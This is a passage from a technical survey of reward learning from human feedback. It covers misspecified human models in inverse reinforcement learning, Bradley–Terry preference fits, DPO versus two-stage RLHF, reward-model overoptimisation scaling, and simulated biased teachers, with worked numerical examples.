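The rewards improve steadily, but the decision about the 27% gamble changes only once the assumed rate passes about 7.4%. In this example, a moderate error in the human model causes only a moderate loss. Even the uncorrected program ranks the three outcomes correctly, and it errs only on gambles with a 25% to 29.8% chance of winning. At worst, it gives up a gamble worth 1.19 for a guaranteed 1, on a scale from 0 to 4.

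### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward. They used inverse reinforcement learning, where the program learns from recorded actions instead of comparisons. The program assumes a rule for how people act given the reward's parameters θ, usually Boltzmann rationality, and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measured the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the real and assumed action probabilities, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

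Their first theorem shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any recording, there is a possible person who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and under every reward, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half its maximum possible value.

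In their illustration, actions are numbers between 0 and 1. A person with θ near 1 prefers high actions, and one with θ near 0 prefers low ones. Someone with θ near 0 might behave just as the model predicts, except for a strong pull towards a narrow range of actions around 1. If the range is narrow enough, this pull adds little to the KL divergence. But if the one recorded action is 1, the program infers that θ is near 1, the opposite extreme.

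Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice. The person's quirk has to sit exactly on the recorded actions, and a fresh recording of the same person would rarely contain them. Averaging over recordings therefore leads to a much better result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

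Here θ\* is the true parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, π\* is how the person acts, and π̃ is how the program assumes they act. The right-hand side averages over the states the person visits. If c is 0.5, an average divergence of 0.01 caps the expected squared error at 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of 0.2. The cap on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the corresponding distance only tenfold.

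The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to curve downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, once raising θ has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues show that this natural-sounding condition can fail in a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

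Flipped labels violate the condition too. At a flip rate of 10%, the chance of a label favouring the worse option never falls below 10%, however large the gap. The logarithm of that chance therefore levels off and becomes convex once the gap exceeds 1.1. The fitted rewards in the table still improve steadily as the assumed flip rate approaches the true one, so the condition isn't necessary for such improvement. Hong and colleagues expect that a weaker condition would be enough.

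Even where the condition holds, the bound can be too loose to use. For a Bradley–Terry choice, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice but 0.018 at a reward gap of 4. At that gap, 2/c exceeds 100. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when the program has the person's discount factor wrong. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula permits an average divergence of 500. A bound that large rules out nothing when the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, as it did in their grid experiments.

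### What the experiments found

In the experiments, the reward error grew much more slowly than these constants suggest. In three grid tasks, the agent could stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or take a dangerous route past lava to a goal worth 3, and the program had to infer the goal's value. The simulated person either underestimated how often moves go astray or cared too little about later rewards, while the program assumed neither bias. As Hong and colleagues strengthened each bias, the reward error grew no faster than in proportion to the divergence.

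They found the same pattern in a modified Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The program had to infer where the pad was, and the simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game.

For the test with human data, ten people played the game. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. The error in the inferred position fell as they moved the program's assumed model in steps from near-optimal play towards this imitation.

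This is encouraging evidence for narrow tasks. But in every experiment, the unknown part of the reward was a single number, which leaves few ways to be badly wrong. The experiments also improved the human model by mixing in more of the correct policy at each step, so every change moved the model directly towards the correct one. A researcher who corrects one bias but leaves three others in place can't be sure of improving the model this directly.

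### How small errors become large

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies exactly which errors in the human model leave the learned reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality meets this standard whatever the pattern of the person's mistakes, as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. If the learned reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the program can be wrong only about how noisy the person is. A program that assumes the person chooses perfectly tolerates no error in the human model.

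Nearly every model fails both standards if the program has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to new states). Skalse and Abate initially presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but left the question open. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this is not guaranteed.

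They disagree with Hong and colleagues first about using squared distance to measure error in the reward. Doubling the true rewards of 0, 1 and 4 to 0, 2 and 8 leaves behaviour unchanged, but the squared distance between the two sets is 17. The faulty fit of 0, 0.78 and 2.61 changes a decision, but its squared distance from the true rewards is only about 2. Squared distance can also be tiny between rewards that lead to opposite behaviour, if both are close to zero.

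Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC instead. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that have no effect on how policies rank, scale both rewards to the same length, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite order, and unrelated rewards score about 0.5. A small STARC distance guarantees that an agent trained on one reward loses little as measured by the other. If the agent can pick any of the three outcomes or randomise between them, the doubled rewards are at distance 0 from the true ones, and the faulty fit is at about 0.03.

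By this measure, no human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is safe against small perturbations. A Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two options picks the first 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. An error of half a percentage point in the assumed behaviour is therefore enough to reverse the inferred goal. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't help, because someone whose reward is 5.01 for one option and 5 for every other is still almost indifferent. In their longer paper on the subject, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards this close to indifference may be rare, so this result is the less worrying part of their case.

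The discount factor causes trouble even when people care a great deal. Skalse and Abate explain why with an agent that can either go straight to the end or pass through one extra state. To put numbers on it, let the program assume a discount factor of 0.90 when the person's is really 0.91, and let the direct route pay nothing. Compare two rewards for the detour:

| | First step | Second step | Value at 0.90 | Value at 0.91 |
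|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward B | 901 | −1000 | 1 | −9 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, so no recording can help the program choose between them. At the person's real discount factor, the detour is worth taking under A but not under B. If the two discount factors were closer together, larger rewards would produce the same reversal. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, a STARC distance below 0.5 can't be guaranteed.

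Wrong assumptions about the dynamics have the same effect. In one of their examples, an agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. The program models the floor as slippery, so a move to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right or on either diagonal. One reward could give 1 for each of the three landings. Another could give -1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With suitable values for the other directions, the two rewards are indistinguishable on the slippery floor. On a floor with good grip, the agent should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

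### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, because they allow different reward functions. Reward B consists of two very large values that almost cancel. Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of parameters fits the data best, which excludes this kind of tie, and in their experiments the program could vary only one number. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and a model fails their test if there is a single bad pair, while Hong and colleagues average over recordings and the states a person visits.

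Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many rewards fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues never establish whether log-concavity is typical. Both objections are fair, but the worst case also requires extreme rewards. In the detour example, the distortion is the shifted payment times the error in the discount factor, or 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If payments were capped at 10, the same error would change the detour's value by at most 0.1.

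A learning algorithm that favours small or simple rewards would also choose A over B. The algorithm can therefore affect whether a slightly wrong human model does great harm, which makes it harder to attribute the damage to the preference model alone. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of candidate rewards might remove some of their negative results, but warn that the set must include the true reward. How often the bad cases arise is an empirical question. Skalse and Abate cite work by Chan and colleagues in which simulated biases caused large errors, which shrank as the assumed model improved.

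### From demonstrations to comparisons

These theorems concern demonstrations more than comparisons, and some apply to comparisons less well than others. To learn a reward from someone's actions, a program has to work backward through the planning that produced them, so it needs a model of how that person discounts the future and what they expect their actions to do. It needs neither if people compare segments by partial return, because that involves no planning.

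The regret model identifies the optimal policies when it is exactly right, but it also gives a developer two more things to get wrong, one of which is the dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour computed from the optimal Q-function is not robust to wrong dynamics. Their argument extends to regret labels, because these depend on the reward only through that function. Comparisons between single answers avoid this problem.

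Wrong dynamics can also enter comparisons through the program's own estimate of what happened. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers tasks in which the program cannot see the full state and has to estimate it. It shows that errors in the estimated state add a term to the error of a Bradley–Terry reward, on top of the usual error from having few labels. Collecting more comparisons reduces the error from having few labels, but the added term depends on how accurate the state estimates are.

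### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when choices do not follow it

For comparisons, the closest counterpart to these results is in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). The paper starts from how often each option beats each other option, without assuming that people have scores in their heads. If some set of scores reproduces these frequencies, a flexible enough model with unlimited data will recover it. If none does, the model learns the scores whose predicted frequencies are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare. When raters disagree, it also depends on how the data combine their judgments, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the fitted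 score as the product of an aggregation rule rather than a neutral human preference.

With flipped labels, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data perfectly and still learn the wrong rewards. When only neighbours are compared, it fits two reward gaps to two frequencies, so it matches both exactly and reaches the lowest possible loss. Comparing the best outcome with the worst would expose the error. Under the fitted rewards, the best would win 93.1% of these comparisons, but with 10% of labels flipped it wins only 88.6%.

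If the developer adds this third pair in equal numbers and refits without modelling the flips, the rewards become 0, 0.67 and 2.31, and the agent still refuses the 27% gamble. But the developer can now work out the flip rate as well as the two reward gaps, because there are three frequencies for three unknowns. This works because the developer already knows what form the noise takes. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose result Skalse and Abate cite, showed that a program cannot learn both a reward and a human model from one dataset just by looking for the simplest combination of the two.

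Pukdee and colleagues simulated the opposite case, where the scores are correct but the frequencies are wrong. They took 16 items with known scores and altered the choice frequencies so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the true scores as the closest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, about as much as when choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. The average error in the predicted frequencies fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 when the model was correct. The low error in the scores doesn't show that misspecification is usually harmless, because they designed the simulation so that the true scores would be the closest fit.

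They also describe a warning sign developers can look for in how a dataset was made. A Bradley–Terry model can always represent the preferences if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, but it may not be able to if someone wrote each chosen response by editing the rejected one.

Even with a correct formula, learning the reward requires suitable pairs. Pukdee and colleagues define a dataset's connectivity as, roughly, how much a difference between two scoring rules would show up in the compared pairs, relative to its size on the responses that matter later. If people only compared the worst outcome with the middle one, no amount of data would reveal anything about the best. To test this on real data, the researchers trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and measured its accuracy on one common test set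 from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Two datasets that concentrate on safety had low connectivity to the test set and reached 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP, which had much higher connectivity, reached 78.4%, and UltraFeedback's own training pairs reached 82.2%, helped by larger differences in score between responses. The eight-point gap between the lowest and highest accuracy came from the data alone, because all four runs used the same preference model and learning algorithm.

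## Why algorithms that share a preference model can still differ

If people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, any difference between two systems that use it must come from the algorithm or the data. DPO and two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model and then trains a policy against it, are a good test case because in theory they should produce the same policy. They will only if the policy and the reward model are both flexible enough, labels are plentiful, and the comparisons cover the responses that matter.

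### Why the two methods should agree

Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. With unlimited labels, two-stage RLHF recovers the differences between these rewards, and the policy depends only on those differences. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the starting policy π_ref by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If π_ref gives each response one third and β is 1, the best policy gives A 24%, B 67% and C 9%.

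DPO fits its own score, h(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), to the same labels, and its loss is lowest when differences in h equal the true reward differences. B's reward is 1 higher than A's, so with β = 1 training should multiply the ratio of B's probability to A's by e, or about 2.7. Doing the same for C again gives 24% for A, 67% for B and 9% for C. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this works for practically any reward function, because subtracting a suitable amount for each prompt turns the reward into the h of some policy.

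The argument holds only if the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so a change that improves one response also affects others.

### A policy with too little freedom

The rewards of 2, 3 and 1 come from *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), which uses them to show how badly DPO can go wrong. The paper's policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely. Raising θ favours A over C and C over B, and lowering it does the opposite. B is the best response, so θ should be negative.

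People prefer A to C 73% of the time. To match that frequency DPO has to raise θ, which pushes B down. The comparisons that involve B pull θ the other way, so the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. With β = 1 and unlimited labels, it works out as follows:

| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons A–C, 5% for each other pair | 54% | 16% | 30% | 1.87 |
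| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Two-stage RLHF, same one-parameter policy | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |
| Either method, unrestricted policy | 24% | 67% | 9% | 2.58 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. More labels or a better optimiser would not help, because these figures are already for the exact minimum of the loss. Poor coverage is not the cause either, because the starting policy gives each response a probability of one third. Two-stage RLHF does better because its reward model has a separate score for each response and so learns the rewards correctly. The policy's limits then restrict only how well it can be optimised for those rewards.

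Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO in general picks, from the rewards its policy can express, the one whose predicted choice frequencies are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by its count. Pukdee and colleagues gave much the same description of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people whose choices do not follow its formula. In Gopalan and colleagues' setting, the choices do follow the formula, and DPO creates the misspecification by using the policy as the reward model. DPO would infer the right difference in score for any single pair, but errors arise when several pairs have to share one parameter.

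Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra adjustable score, restricted so that it cannot change which policy is best when the KL penalty is heavy. In the example, the extra scores can raise A and B together, which lets the model fit the preference for A over C without changing θ. The fitted θ is then −0.5 whatever the mix of pairs, which gives an average reward of 2.20. (A penalty of β = 1 is too light for the method to reach the full 2.42.) Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. Both methods assume Bradley–Terry choices, so a difference in preference model can't explain the gap. Misspecification may not explain all of it either, since the extra scores could also compensate for mislabelled pairs.

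A faulty preference model shows up differently in the data. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the fact that under Bradley–Terry the log-odds of the choices must sum to zero around any three responses. In the example they are −1 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −1 for C over A. In the previous section's example, with 10% of labels flipped, the log-odds are 0.78 and 1.83 for the two neighbouring pairs but 2.05 for the best outcome against the worst, which is 0.56 less than their sum. No set of scores can reproduce such frequencies. Wills and colleagues bound DPO's excess loss by one term for this mismatch and another for the limits of the network, and show that a larger network shrinks only the second term.

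An algorithm can sometimes compensate for a wrong preference model. Liu and colleagues describe DRPO, a method whose estimates are correct, given unlimited data, if either the preference model or the assumed reference policy is right. A developer who generated the responses with their own model knows the reference policy, so in principle DRPO's estimates can be correct even if the developer's preference model is wrong.

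### Which method wins in which case

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out how each method performs with unlimited data and perfect optimisation when the policy, the reward model or both are too limited. They measure performance as true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
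|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Tie, and both are optimal | DPO wins or ties |
| Policy cannot express the optimum | Two-stage RLHF wins or ties | Either can win |

Two-stage RLHF does better in the one-parameter policy example, but DPO does better if the policy is unrestricted and the reward model can only give A and B the same score. Two-stage RLHF then makes A and B equally likely, while DPO still learns that B is better. If the policy and the reward model are both inadequate but can express exactly the same differences in reward, the methods do equally well because they learn the same imperfect reward. If one is more flexible than the other, either method can do better, as Shi and colleagues show with constructed examples.

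Online DPO keeps collecting comparisons on the policy's own outputs during training. This does not make up for a policy that is too limited, even with a sampling scheme designed for the purpose. But online DPO can beat both other methods when the policy and the reward model are equally limited, because the new comparisons are between responses the policy now produces.

Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the weaker part if the two networks are the same size. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so even its first token has to reflect how good the likely continuations are. Its target therefore depends on both the true reward and what the starting model tends to write. The networks are often different sizes, though. In OpenAI's InstructGPT, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy 175 billion,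 which makes the reward model more likely to be limited.

Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a small language model, with an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, two-stage RLHF beat online DPO. When they instead trained only the reward model's last block and output layer, online DPO won. Both results match the table. In the frozen-policy runs, though, two-stage RLHF used the true reward, so those runs show the value of a perfect reward model, not of one learned from labels.

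### Few labels, and labels that all agree

The methods can also differ when both networks are flexible enough but labels are scarce. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token responses whose reward depends on only k of d features at the first token. A reward model can take advantage of how few features matter, so its error after n comparisons is proportional to k log d/n. DPO's policy has to include the value of the second token in the probability of the first, which can make that probability depend on all d features, so its error falls only as d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO needs around 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error if the constants are similar.

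The reward model achieves this rate only with an estimator that limits the number of features it uses, which takes a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues also give an estimator that needs less computation, but its guaranteed error falls only with the square root of k log d/n. At the sample sizes where their lower bound for DPO applies, that guarantee is weaker than DPO's. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, however, a reward model trained in the ordinary way predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer.

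*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, identifies another problem with DPO when data are scarce. When one response always wins, DPO's fitted score difference grows without limit, as described in the first section. Dividing an infinite difference by β leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, however heavy the KL penalty is.

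A small sample of labels often favours only one response, even though people seldom all agree. If people choose a response 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three labels all favour it, and a single label can never show disagreement. The correct score difference is 1.39, which at β = 1 would multiply the odds of the preferred response by 4. When the labels are unanimous, however, training a sufficiently flexible policy with DPO pushes these odds towards infinity.

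Two-stage RLHF fits its reward model with the same labels and loss as DPO, yet Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think unanimous labels cause it fewer problems. In practice, reward models do not fit such labels perfectly, partly because developers regularise them. Their score differences therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still constrains the policy when it is trained. DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward model, although a developer can still stop training early.

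IPO avoids the infinite differences by rewarding the policy for its win rate instead of the log-odds of winning. On the log-odds scale, raising a win rate from 98% to 99.3% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. IPO rewards the second improvement about 18 times as much. The KL penalty also still constrains the policy when labels are unanimous, since doubling the penalty halves the fitted log-ratio. Under the rule from the first section, IPO changes the preference model, and that change corrects a weakness in how the algorithm handles small samples.

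*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. If training cuts both probabilities to a thousandth of their original values, the loss stays the same, but the policy now almost always generates other responses.

### Responses that nobody compared

Annotators may never have seen some of the possible responses. If people compare only A and B, DPO learns to raise B's probability relative to A's by a factor of 2.7 and learns nothing about C. A policy that gives C 90%, B 7.3% and A 2.7% has the same loss as the optimal policy, even though its average true reward is only 1.17. PPO samples responses from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to them, which discourages drift towards C. DPO doesn't measure how far the policy has moved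 on responses outside the compared pairs.

Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs, such as DPO and IPO, need data that cover every policy they might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best policy. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, combines the two approaches by applying the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and a KL penalty to fresh outputs.

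PPO still needs a score for C, which the reward model estimates from C's resemblance to A and B. If the estimate is too high, PPO makes C more likely, and only the KL penalty limits the increase.

### Optimising harder against an imperfect reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as an optimiser exploits errors in a reward model. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its "gold" scores as the true reward. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels it generated. They then optimised against the trained models with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As optimisation continued, the trained model's score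 kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

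The decline under best-of-n sampling came from errors due to the reward models' limited size and training data, and a wrong preference model cannot explain it. The gold model always marked the better response as preferred, and best-of-n only needs the responses to each prompt to be ranked correctly. Larger reward models and more data both led to higher gold scores, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance.

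The algorithm also mattered when the reward model was held fixed, since PPO peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. Adding a KL penalty to PPO, however, had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

True reward falls during optimisation only if the reward model's errors favour the responses being selected. Random error alone does not cause a decline. If the model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in score would be a gain in true reward, and harder optimisation would never reduce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can improve steadily, decline at once, or decline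 and then recover, depending on conditions.

DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete, and concludes that the two-stage pipeline is not the cause.

How far to optimise depends on the amount of preference data, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

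$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Picking the best of N draws from a normal distribution gains about √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so log M limits the gain however an algorithm uses the labels. K also limits the gain, because picking the best of N responses moves the policy by a divergence of about log N. A developer should therefore increase K with log M, since a lower K wastes information in the labels and a higher one risks optimising for the reward model's errors. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so labels give no information about responses outside the compared pairs, whereas real reward models do generalise to such responses.

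Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label comparisons, then training smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of them. With noiseless labels, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward each model could reach. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern held when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and when Bradley–Terry noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest models, log M fits about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

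### How the value of one choice depends on the other

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula can illustrate how the choice of preference model and the strength of optimisation affect each other. They varied the size and data of the reward model and not its assumptions about people, so the figures here are invented. Let a be 1, and let a better preference model reduce b from 0.25 to 0.125. The gains in true reward are then:

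| | Light optimisation: best of about 6 (d = 1) | Heavy optimisation: best of about 22,000 (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse preference model (b = 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Better preference model (b = 0.125) | 0.88 | 1.88 |

With light optimisation, using the better preference model increases the gain by only 0.13, so a researcher who tested only that setting would conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. With heavy optimisation, the increase is 1.13. Moving from light to heavy optimisation adds a full point with the better preference model, but a researcher who used only the worse one would find no difference, because the two results lie on opposite sides of the peak.

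## Simulated people: changing the assumed preference model

To measure how much error a wrong model of people causes, an experimenter has to know what those people really want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give two reasons why recruiting human subjects doesn't solve this. People have a mixture of biases, and an experimenter can't give a subject just one. Subjects could report their own reward functions, but the experimenter would have to interpret the reports using assumptions about the subjects' biases, and errors in those assumptions would go unnoticed. Many researchers therefore use simulated teachers, which are programs that give feedback from a known reward by a known rule. The researchers can then make the learner assume a different rule, keep everything else the same, and compare the reward it infers with the true one.

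### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues built their simulated people from the Bellman update, the formula that value iteration applies over and over to find the best achievable total from each state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here P(s'|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s'. Changing one part of the formula at a time produces a different bias:

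| Part of the formula | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann noise |
| P | Good outcomes seem likelier, or chance seems more or less controllable than it is | Optimism, illusion of control |
| r | Large amounts count for less, and losses weigh differently from gains | Prospect bias |
| Sum of present and future reward | The highest single reward counts, not the total | Extremal bias |
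| γ | Later rewards count for too little, or not at all after a few steps | Myopia |

A parameter sets the strength of each bias. The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and the program had to infer which of 64 reward functions each person had. It saw up to 30 actions and used Bayes' rule to compute the exact probability of every candidate. The score was the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, a program that ignores the data scores 4.16, and one that is certain of the right answer scores 0.

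Chan and colleagues then made the program assume that everyone was Boltzmann-rational, whatever their real bias. It did so badly that ignoring the data could have been better. In one of their examples, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too far away for them to consider. A program that assumes this person is far-sighted concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. More actions of the same kind make it more confident in this mistake. If it assigns the true reward a probability of 1 in 1,000, its log loss is 6.9. But log loss penalizes confident errors heavily and doesn't measure how well a policy trained on the inferred reward would do.

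A biased person can also be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the program knows the bias. This was true at some strength of every bias except the prospect bias. Optimists were the most informative, followed by people who treat outcomes as almost random. For example, suppose a person chooses between an action that gives a reward of θ and one that gives no reward. A rational person always takes the first if θ is positive, so the program can't learn the size of θ from their choices. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% of the time if θ is 2.

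Chan and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated driver who has to merge into a lane between two other cars. The program knew how many steps ahead the driver planned:

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward | Similarity of fitted to true reward (1 = same direction) | Return from using the fitted reward (1 = optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
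| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The information column comes from a test with four possible rewards, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way under all four. Short-sighted drivers who care a lot about speed leave the road to overtake, which reveals their preference. The information gains are almost exactly those expected from behaviour that splits the four rewards two and two (0.693) or three and one (0.562).

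The other two columns come from an approximate method. Chan and colleagues started it from the true reward to keep it from getting stuck, so its absolute scores are too favorable. Even so, the most accurate reward did not produce the best driving, and a reward with a similarity of only 0.35 achieved 86% of the possible gain over driving straight ahead. As in the grid example of the first section, lower reward error did not guarantee lower policy error.

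The Boltzmann assumption also harmed inference in the driving task. In many cases, the program did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. Confusing two forms of myopia also did less harm than ignoring myopia altogether. These results agree with Hong and colleagues' finding that the reward error shrinks as the human model improves.

### Adjusting only the level of noise

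The Boltzmann formula can include a rationality coefficient β, which multiplies the value of each option. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. Chan and colleagues' default program assumed β = 10, so part of the damage might come from overestimating how reliably people choose, and only the rest from overlooking their particular bias.

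Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared three programs that differ in how they model the person's feedback. The default program uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The fitted program uses the same formula but estimates β beforehand from the person's feedback on four known rewards. The oracle program uses the exact rule that generates the feedback. Each program infers the values of four tile colours on a 10-by-10 grid from five responses, using exact Bayesian inference over 1,000 candidate rewards. The responses are demonstrations, comparisons of two routes, or e-stops, in which the person halts the agent at a point of their choice. Ghosal and colleagues measured normalised regret, which is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for one no better than random.

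When the simulated people were much noisier than the default program assumed, the fitted program clearly beat the default and roughly matched the oracle. When they were more reliable than assumed, the default program did little harm to the policy, although the squared error of its reward went up.

Overestimating β is worse because a single mistake by the person can then lead the program to all but rule out the true reward. Suppose a person picks a route worth 2 less than the alternative. Given the true reward, the probability of that choice is 27% if the program assumes β = 0.5, 12% if it assumes β = 1, and about 1 in 22,000 if it assumes β = 5.

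Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low β when unsure. They also argue that if a person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β. This claim is too strong, because a reward that scores the chosen route 4 points above the alternative makes the choice more probable than one that scores it 1 point above, even if 1 is correct. The simulations support the recommendation better than this argument does. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also supports it better, since a program with little data did best there when it assumed a less rational expert than the real one.

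Ghosal and colleagues next gave their simulated people biases of the kind Chan and colleagues had used. For demonstrations by people with both myopia and the extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default program, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with the oracle. Fitting a single number therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the default and the oracle, and the remaining difference is within the margins of error. In other cases the fitted program often stayed well behind the oracle, and for optimists it did no better than the default.

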